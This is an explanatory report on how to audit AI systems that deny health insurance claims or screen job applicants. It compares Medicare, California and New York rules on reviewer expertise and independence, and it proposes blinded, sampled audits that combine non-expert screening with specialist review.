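The plan decides case by case who has the right expertise. Many commenters told CMS that "expertise" was too vague, and some suggested more specific requirements, such as a minimum number of years of training or of relevant procedures performed. CMS rejected these to give plans flexibility. It said it would monitor how the standard worked and might add more detail later.

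California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, deals specifically with AI and took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. A California State Assembly analysis says that, under the bill, only a licensed physician or another provider who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care. This requirement is about as demanding as the Medicare Advantage rule. Including delays is useful because an insurer could otherwise leave a request unanswered without formally refusing it.

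Both rules apply only when an insurer is about to approve less care than the patient's doctor requested. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, but neither rule requires a review when the insurer approves a request in full.

Neither rule requires an independent reviewer either. Medicare separately contracts with outside Quality Improvement Organizations to review patients' care. When CMS decides whether an organisation can perform these case reviews, the factors it considers include access to physicians with the appropriate expertise and specialization, according to eCFR's *§ 475.102 Requirements for performing case reviews*. These organisations review care whether or not AI was involved, but they come closer than insurers' own clinicians to combining independence with domain expertise.

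Normally a peer of the treating doctor makes the initial decision to deny a service. If no peer is available, another medical doctor or osteopath may make it, according to regulations reproduced by FindLaw.

### Registered AI auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed the first American laws on who may audit AI, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 1 January 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations. Neither law requires companies to have an audit.

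To register under AB 1405, an auditor must tell the state:

- its name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it has;
- the services it offers;
- its standard procedure, with references to recognised standards.

None of this tests whether the auditor knows anything about the sector where the AI system is used. A firm with excellent AI credentials could register and then audit a system that decides on spinal injections, without employing or consulting a clinician.

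The rules on independence are much more demanding. An auditor can't accept work if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who in the past 12 months was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the law's requirements on independence and reporting.

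The audit report must state its scope and objectives, its results with supporting documents, its limitations, and how the company should fix any deficiencies. It must also state whether the company followed its own safety standards, and include a signed statement of compliance. The auditor must keep reports and evidence for at least ten years.

A sound report could still miss the error in the invented patient's case. Suppose the insurer's internal standard requires the AI system to compare pain scores, and the system does so correctly every time. The auditor could truthfully report that the company followed its standard. Only someone who knew the coverage rule would see that the standard was wrong. The requirement to describe the audit's limitations might help, but only if the auditor realised that not checking the standard against the coverage rule was a limitation.

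SB 813 requires applicants for its higher tier to show that they can assess the risks of AI and choose suitable metrics and methods. This is expertise in AI risk, although choosing the right metric for a medical system would also take some medical knowledge. The state could require sector knowledge in its detailed criteria, which it must publish by 1 May 2027.

The laws also cover only audits of the controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who reads individual refusals and decides whether each was right is probably not conducting such an audit, so the registration rules might not apply to them. In a lawsuit over harm from a company's AI, an audit under SB 813 is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Companies therefore have some reason to commission an audit, and perhaps to prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find much.

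### Standards for auditors who need an expert

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes a company uses to govern its AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which allows auditors to bring in technical experts who work under an auditor's direction. A certifier auditing an insurer could therefore bring a spine specialist. But the certificate concerns how the insurer manages its AI, and an insurer that manages it well can still wrongly refuse to cover an injection.

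Financial auditors have long had to check figures they can't judge alone, such as the value of a mine or the future cost of a pension scheme. ISA 620, an international auditing standard, allows the auditor to use an expert from another field. The auditor must check that the expert is competent and objective, and must understand the field well enough to define the expert's task and evaluate the result. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

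Under ISA 620, an auditor can audit a mining company without being a geologist, but must be able to ask whether the geologist used sensible assumptions and reliable data. A layperson who audits medical decisions may struggle to evaluate a medical expert's report in this way, because they can't tell a good medical answer from a bad one. An experienced audit firm would at least know how to check the expert's credentials, conflicts of interest and source data.

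California's registration rules, as Mondaq summarises them, include no comparable duty to recognise when an audit needs an outside expert. Adding one would be a modest change. Auditors would have to explain how they got the knowledge they needed, but the state wouldn't have to decide which specialist should check each kind of AI system.

### One violation found in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

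In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of that enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city had missed, while the city had found only one. If all 17 were real, the city had caught about one violation in 18, but its true rate may be better because some may not have been violations.

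According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list incomplete documentation, inadequate reviews of the bias audits, and too little effort to look for violations without waiting for a complaint. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

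None of these accounts names a lack of skills as the cause. Inaccurate reviews could result from staff not understanding what they were reading, but also from haste or poor instructions. The Comptroller's staff audit public bodies and presumably aren't recruitment specialists, yet they found far more potential violations in the same companies. This suggests that better procedures would have helped a good deal even without more domain expertise.

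Part of the problem was that, according to the Comptroller's summary as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI or hadn't posted an audit. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants often don't know that an employer uses a hiring tool, so they are unlikely to complain.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decision-making, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. A reviewer's expertise might matter more here. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and the employer says that its recruiters make every decision. Someone who knows recruitment would ask how many recruiters read past the first 30 names, but an official without that knowledge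 might accept the employer's description.

The audits themselves require little knowledge of hiring. Gerchick and co-authors (2025) collected every audit report they could find as of early November 2024, 44 in all, covering 116 audits of automated tools. They note that even some of the auditors say this work isn't a holistic evaluation of a hiring tool.

Such an audit mainly compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.70. The employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 by levelling down, selecting only 35% of men and still 28% of women. A hiring expert could ask whether the tool was picking good candidates from either group, which the comparison doesn't measure.

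### How strict should the qualifications be?

The case for requiring the same specialty rests partly on evidence that specialists recognise bad advice more often, as radiologists did in the 2021 X-ray experiment. Some commenters told CMS that reviewers without the relevant knowledge and training put patients at risk. One argued that a plan without enough specialists should have to suspend its prior authorization requirement until it could hire them. This would shift the burden of the shortage from the patient to the insurer, but needless treatments would also go unchecked.

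A strict rule is also easier to enforce. One commenter pointed out that anyone can verify a reviewer's specialty from their credentials, but that "expertise in the field" is hard to verify. This matters especially when the outside auditor isn't a clinician. Such an auditor could check the reviewers of 500 refusals against a register of specialists in an afternoon. But to judge whether a particular nurse had appropriate expertise for a particular request, they would first need to know what the request involved.

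Insurers mostly objected to the cost. Suppose a specialist's review costs $60 more than a generalist's. Each additional wrongful refusal prevented would then cost $3,000 if specialists prevent one more in every 50 reviews, or $30,000 if they prevent one more in every 500. Spending $30,000 would be hard to justify for a $1,000 injection but might be worthwhile for a cancer treatment. One commenter told CMS that same-specialty review brings only a marginal benefit in common cases. If that is true, it would favour strict rules for unusual or dangerous treatments and looser ones elsewhere.

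Commenters also worried about shortages of specialists and delays. Finding the right specialist takes time, and CMS didn't extend the deadlines, which were then 14 days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Under a strict rule, a plan that can't find a specialist before the deadline has to approve the request, break the rule or answer late.

Strict rules can undermine independence. Small insurers may operate in areas with only one or two specialists of a given type, or where all of them belong to the same medical group, and those specialists would have a financial interest in the care they review. The federal rule reduces this problem by accepting a licence from any American state, so a plan in rural Oklahoma could hire a reviewer in Boston. The problem would be much greater if CMS had adopted another suggestion from the consultation, that reviewers hold a licence in the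 state where the patient receives care.

CMS sided mostly with the insurers. It argued that health professionals' training overlaps enough for a reviewer from another field to judge many requests. It also said that the similar standard for appeals had long protected patients adequately. The Hospitalist (2023) reported that physician groups welcomed the new rule as a whole but were disappointed by this part.

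Physicians have their own interests in these rules. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored SB 1120 and argued in *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* that an algorithm doesn't fully understand a patient's history and needs. That may well be true, but a law that reserves refusals for clinicians also creates work for them and protects treatments they are paid to provide. A same-specialty rule would strengthen both effects.

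The doctors may still be right. Insurers also have a financial interest, in looser rules, and patients can't easily judge which side to believe. A specialist who works for the insurer may be less inclined to protect colleagues' income, but their employer saves money on every refusal. Requiring a specialty addresses what reviewers know but doesn't settle who should pay them.

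## How can an audit join outside independence with domain knowledge?

Outsiders can run the audit while specialists judge the substance of each decision, such as whether a patient needed an injection. The outsiders choose the cases, hide the AI's answers, appoint the specialists and publish the results. Hospitals and a cancer registry have used parts of this arrangement, but none of the studies below tests all of it on AI decisions.

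### What outsiders can judge

The table divides the questions in an audit of spinal injections.

| | A non-expert can find out | A specialist has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Whether a clinician signed the refusal before the deadline | Whether the clinician's reasons make medical sense |
| Consistency | Whether the AI system changes its answer when only the patient's name changes | Whether two patients with different records should get the same answer |
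| Disparities | Whether approval rates differ between two regions | Whether patients in one region need more injections |
| Public values | How many needless injections people would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal | How many of each a looser threshold would cause |

The name test comes from a 2020 article by Kusner and Loftus, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus suggest it for online treatment recommendations by health professionals, but an auditor could try it on an AI system without knowing any medicine. They also warn that few things are as easy to change as a name, so the test can underestimate discrimination.

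Doctors have no special authority over the last row. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated a missed disease as twice as bad as a false alarm, but patients and taxpayers might choose a different ratio.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied how members of the public judge whole AI systems. They analysed answers from 110 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read descriptions of up to three of 13 government AI systems, one of which ranks applicants for public housing. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be and named the groups it might harm.

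On a scale from 1 to 5, the public's ratings averaged 4.33 for a system that detects immigration fraud and 3.20 for one that optimises renewable energy. Ratings also rose with the severity of harm the researchers expected, but only by 0.14 points for each point on the researchers' own five-point scale. The public's ratings of the mildest and most severe systems would therefore differ by only about half a point.

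About 82% of participants named at least one of the groups that the researchers considered at risk, but on average participants found only 52% of these groups. They were good at spotting risks related to race but poor at spotting risks to parents (29%) or related to age (43%).

A panel would probably do better than one person. If each member had an independent 52% chance of noticing a group, a panel of three would notice it 89% of the time. For parents, though, three people with a 29% chance each would still miss the risk more than a third of the time.

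The standard in this study was the researchers' own opinion, not measured harm. Participants had passed a short quiz on AI bias and seen a worked example with a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards concerns about equality. They never saw an individual decision or an error rate. The results give some support for asking laypeople whom a system might hurt, but they don't show that laypeople can tell a right refusal from a wrong one.

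### Cost is not need

Sometimes a single piece of domain knowledge is enough for an auditor to know which numbers to compare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

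An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found little wrong, even though unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two people have the same severe diabetes, but one person's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000 because she can't easily get to a clinic. An accurate prediction of cost will put her further down the list for help.

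Knowing this, the researchers compared the algorithm's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, according to HealthExec.

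The comparison was mostly arithmetic, so a non-expert could have made it once someone pointed out that cost is a poor measure of illness when access to care is unequal. But the auditor would also have needed the right data. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outsiders who lack access to an algorithm's training data and objective (what it learns to predict) can document a disparity but only guess at its cause.

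*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that several groups may each have lacked part of the necessary knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access affects costs, compliance teams may not have known how to test for disparities, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect poor access. This is a plausible reading rather than a finding. The 2019 study also concerned only one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

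### A panel that questioned its clinicians

One way to combine different kinds of knowledge is to have people from different fields review a model together. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel of nine people who reviewed AI models for medical images. It had two clinicians, two social scientists, a researcher who studied how people use medical devices, and four AI researchers. The panel used StylEx, a method that alters an image to show which visible features influence a model's prediction.

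The clinicians and AI researchers first described each feature and looked for a medical explanation. The social scientists and the device researcher then questioned that explanation and suggested others. After that, the full panel discussed the possible causes and agreed on how to classify the finding, for example as a known medical link or a probable result of bias.

One model linked a larger upper lung volume with a lower probability that the patient was Black. A clinician pointed out that larger lung volumes are associated with COPD, a chronic lung disease more common in White populations. After discussing social causes, the panel concluded that racial differences in screening and diagnosis had probably distorted the link. Another model associated eyeliner with low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The clinicians suggested menstruation as an explanation, and the panel also asked whether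 the link would still appear in a dataset of only women.

Nobody had tested these alternative explanations, so the panel may have replaced one wrong explanation with another. In the COPD case, for example, the model used images of the patients' lungs, not their diagnoses. Unequal diagnosis could still have affected which patients had X-rays, but someone would need to check whether it did.

The order of the discussion may also have anchored the social scientists to the first explanation they saw. According to *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), they had access to the clinicians' notes before giving their views. An audit could avoid this by having outsiders write down their questions before hearing from the specialists.

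Google funded the work and the models' developers sat on the panel, so this was not an external audit. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that such panels are hard to assemble, are affected by their members' biases, and need a skilled facilitator to keep members from using their status to overrule others. They also say it would have been prudent to recruit Black panellists with experience of racism in health care. UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI*, an interview with one of the researchers, recommends adding community members and patient advocates.

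A panel of nine can examine a system's general patterns but can't read thousands of refusals. Individual decisions need a cheaper procedure.

### Choosing cases and hiding the AI's answer

The auditor should draw separate random samples of refusals and approvals. In the earlier example of a one-sided audit, 20 of 670 refusals and 50 of 330 approvals were wrong. A specialist would have to read about 335 refusals to find ten wrong ones, but only about 66 approvals. Someone who read 66 of each would expect to find about two wrong refusals, and might conclude too quickly that refusals were not a problem.

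Complaints belong in a separate pile, because mixing them with the random samples would spoil any estimate of the error rate.

Next, someone should remove the AI's answer from each file. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding that answer from auditors and cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

Evidence also supports judging first and comparing afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. In calculations on ten existing datasets, with tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

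Most of the benefit came from cases where the AI was right. When the first person disagreed with a correct AI, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who saw the advice switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, separate judging was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. This is a serious weakness in an audit, which is meant to find the AI's mistakes, so it is essential to check some of the agreements too.

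Separate judging also works only if the first person knows something. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a specialist who breaks ties is right 95% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent. A layperson who guesses will disagree with the AI on half the cases, and final accuracy will be 92.5%, the same as if a random half of the cases went to the specialist. If the layperson is right 70% of the time, only 34% of cases go to the specialist and accuracy reaches 95.3%.

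A non-expert who can't judge medical need can still collect facts before seeing the AI's answer. For the invented patient, the reviewer could follow written criteria to find every pain and function score from before and after the last injection and calculate each change. The reviewer would then see that the refusal mentioned only pain and have a good reason to flag it.

### Sending flagged cases to a specialist

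Suppose 1,000 AI decisions include 100 wrong ones. A non-expert flags 60 of the wrong decisions and 90 of the right ones, and a specialist reviews all 150 flagged decisions. The specialist corrects 54 of the 60 flagged errors and wrongly overturns 3 of the 90 right decisions. The number of right decisions rises from 900 to 951.

The table compares this with other ways of using the same two people.

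| Method | Files the specialist reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 90.0% |
| Non-expert overturns everything they flag | 0 | 87.0% |
| Specialist reads 150 files chosen at random | 150 | 90.9% |
| Specialist reads the 150 flagged files | 150 | 95.1% |
| Specialist reads everything | 1,000 | 96.0% |

A non-expert lowers accuracy when ruling alone, but saves the specialist work by flagging files for review. By reading only the flagged files, the specialist gets 85% of the gain from reading everything, with 15% of the reading. In the earlier accuracy formula, sending flagged files to the specialist cuts the rate of wrongful reversals from 10% to about 0.3%.

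These figures assume that flagged files are no harder for the specialist than other files, which may be optimistic. The gain also shrinks as the AI improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same non-expert would flag 6 of them along with 99 correct ones. The specialist would correct five or six errors and wrongly overturn about three correct decisions. The specialist would therefore review roughly 50 files for each net improvement, compared with three in the original example.

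A specialist who knows a file has been flagged may go looking for a fault. The auditor can reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged files, and by asking for the specialist's ruling before revealing the flag or the AI's answer.

The instructions for ruling on disputed cases also need to be settled beforehand. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which an AI judge checked possible errors. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. People might be less sensitive to wording, but an auditor who can change the instructions after seeing the results could still get almost any error rate they want.

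### Checking what nobody flagged

In the example, 40 errors remain among the 850 decisions that nobody flagged, so the specialist should also read a random sample of those decisions. A sample of 85 should contain about 4 of the 40 errors.

That estimate is rough because the sample could easily contain anywhere from one to eight errors by chance, which would give estimates of 10 to 80 missed errors overall. The true share of wrong decisions is 4.7%. If the auditor repeated the exercise every month for a year, the combined sample of 1,020 files would narrow the estimated share to between about 3.5% and 6%.

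The specialist's own mistakes matter more here than for flagged cases. At the same rates as before, the specialist would recognise three or four of the 4 real errors, but would also mistake about three of the 81 right decisions for errors. The sample would appear to contain six errors, so the auditor would estimate about 60 missed errors instead of 40. A second specialist, who doesn't know the first one's answers, should reread the apparent errors and some of the other decisions.

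The auditor should also check some flagged cases in which the specialist agreed with the AI. The specialist let 93 of the 150 flagged decisions stand, including 6 wrong ones. If a second specialist reread a random third of the 93, that sample should include about two of the errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing cases of agreement because both sides may have made the same mistake.

### Hearing from the doctor and following the patient

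The doctor who requested the treatment should be able to reply before the specialist's ruling becomes final. The invented patient's doctor could settle her case with one sentence pointing to the questionnaire. A doctor may also know something that isn't in the file, such as why the patient stopped physiotherapy.

The doctor's reply should go to the specialist, since a non-expert might find any confident medical explanation convincing. The specialist should make a first ruling before seeing the reply, so that the auditor can see how often replies change the result. Doctors usually want approval, so if nearly every reply turns a refusal into an approval, the replies may be adding information, pressure or both.

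The auditor could check the decisions without relying on anyone's opinion of the file by asking approved and refused patients for the same pain and function scores three months later. The results would need careful interpretation, because a refused patient who recovers might have recovered faster with the injection, and approved patients may have been sicker from the start.

Comparing patients close to a cut-off would make the groups more alike. Under Medicare's rule, a patient whose pain and function improved by 48% after the last injection doesn't qualify for another, while one who improved by 52% may. Patients just below and just above 50% should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their later health could show whether the next injection helped. A statistician could do most of this without medical training. The comparison would need many patients, and it would fail if doctors adjusted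 scores to move patients past the cut-off.

### Two-stage reviews in practice

Reviewers divided work this way long before current AI. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, nurses and medical-records staff searched hospital charts for warning signs on a written list, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then judged whether medical care had harmed the patients whose charts matched. The screeners didn't have to decide whether anyone had been injured, but they could miss harm that left none of the listed signs.

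*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch study that used a similar sequence, except that the AI checked the doctors rather than the reverse. The study analysed 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. Software compared each image with the radiologist's written report and flagged 5,289 cases in which the report might have missed something.

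An external radiologist then reviewed the flagged cases without access to the patients' earlier images, spending about three seconds on each. The radiologist kept 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as important missed findings. In one, the original report had called the X-ray normal, but the patient had a lung tumour that had spread from ovarian cancer.

The local radiologists rejected the other 12: seven because they weren't convinced that the finding was there, three because it was already known and hadn't changed since earlier images, and two because it wasn't clinically important. The three known findings show that an outsider with the right specialty can still miss what is in the patient's history, so someone with access to that history should be able to reply.

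Because of the first stage, the hospitals' radiologists had to read only 47 cases instead of 5,289. But nobody checked a random sample of the 5,242 flagged cases that the external radiologist dismissed, or of the 19,815 that the software never flagged. If even 0.5% of the dismissed cases contained an important finding, the external radiologist missed about 26 such cases, nearly as many as the whole process found.

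The study supports using a quick screen before a careful ruling. It is weaker evidence about independence, because the external radiologist was independent of the hospitals but worked for the company that sold the software. The study also had no non-expert reviewers.

The cancer registry in British Columbia, Canada, followed several of the sampling and blinding rules more closely. Each year, older software picked out about 127,000 pathology reports that seemed to describe tumours the registry should record, but about 38,000 of them did not qualify. The registry introduced language models to sort these reports. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes how the registry's own experts checked the models without seeing the models' answers.

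They calculated the sample size with a formula from clinical trials:

*N* = 2 · ((1.96 + 1.96) / *δ*)² · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *δ* is the largest acceptable difference between the models' accuracy and the experts', and *p* is the experts' expected accuracy. The two values of 1.96 set the acceptable risks of a wrong conclusion. With *δ* at 2% and *p* at 98%, the experts had to read 1,506 reports. Reducing *δ* to 1% would quadruple the sample. If *p* were 90%, they would have to read 6,915 reports with *δ* still at 2%.

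In development tests, the first model correctly classified 98% of the reports that belonged in the registry and 90% of those that didn't. In the audit, these figures were 85% and 70%. If about 89,000 reports a year belonged in the registry, the model would have wrongly excluded about 13,000 of them, compared with the 1,800 expected from its test results.

The team found that the training data contained too many examples of some rare kinds of tumour and that the model was needlessly complicated. They trained a simpler system on a random selection of reports, and it passed a second audit. The registry has since divided the audit into twelve monthly parts, which take less of the experts' time at once and reveal problems sooner.

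This is good evidence that a blind audit by domain experts can expose a fault that ordinary testing misses. But the auditors worked for the registry, so the audit wasn't external. The sample also included only reports that the older software had selected, so if that software missed a tumour, neither the language model nor the experts would see the report.

### Problems with relying on specialists

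Specialists may share the beliefs that caused an AI system's errors. If pain specialists and the AI's developers learned from the same flawed guideline, a blind review will confirm the AI's decisions. Following patients gives some protection, because their pain can persist even when everyone agrees with the guideline. Outsiders can also ask naive questions, such as why a health system measures need by cost, although a layperson may not know which ones are worth pursuing.

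Specialists may also have too much sympathy for the people they judge. In the X-ray study, the hospitals' radiologists reviewed reports from their own institutions and rejected a quarter of the suspected misses. They may well have been right, but the study can't show whether loyalty influenced them. An external auditor could remove the names of the doctors and companies involved and send such cases to specialists elsewhere.

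The auditor should choose the specialists, pay them the same fee whatever they decide, and assign files at random. This resembles a financial auditor's duty to check that an outside expert is competent and objective. Random assignment also makes it easier to spot a specialist with an unusual overturn rate. In the example, the specialist overturned 57 of the 150 flagged decisions. If two similar specialists each read a random 75, each should overturn about 28 or 29. If one overturned only 10, a non-expert could see that the gap needed explaining, but not which specialist was right.

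Specialists often disagree even when they have no reason to favour anyone. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

Some disagreements between specialists, such as whether the record contains a function score, are due to mistakes that further discussion can resolve. Others, such as how long a patient should try physiotherapy before an injection, are defensible differences of opinion. The auditor should keep every specialist's original answer and publish the number of cases on which they disagreed, because reporting only a final ruling would make the evidence look more certain than it is.

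Someone must also decide in advance which rule applies when specialists disagree. Suppose two of them disagree about 30 of the AI's refusals. If patients get the benefit of the doubt, 30 more people will have injections than if the AI's decisions stand. Medical knowledge can't settle which rule is fairer, so a public panel would be a good choice to decide.

The scarcity of specialists is harder to solve. In the example, a specialist must read 235 files for every 1,000 decisions, including the sample of unflagged cases. At that rate, Washington state would need about 1,460 hours of specialists' time a year, instead of the 6,200 estimated earlier. That is less than one full-time job, although second readings would add to it.

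A less selective non-expert would eliminate much of the saving. If they flagged 30% of the correct decisions instead of 10%, they would send the specialist 330 files per 1,000 instead of 150, without finding any more errors. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, 22% to 49% of cases would have needed a second person to break the tie. They suggest giving that role to the most skilled people, because it is needed in only a minority of cases.

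Some health systems couldn't spare even that much specialist time. Outsiders could still check deadlines, test whether the AI system treats identical files alike, and compare approval rates. They should then state in their report that nobody has checked whether the medical decisions were right.
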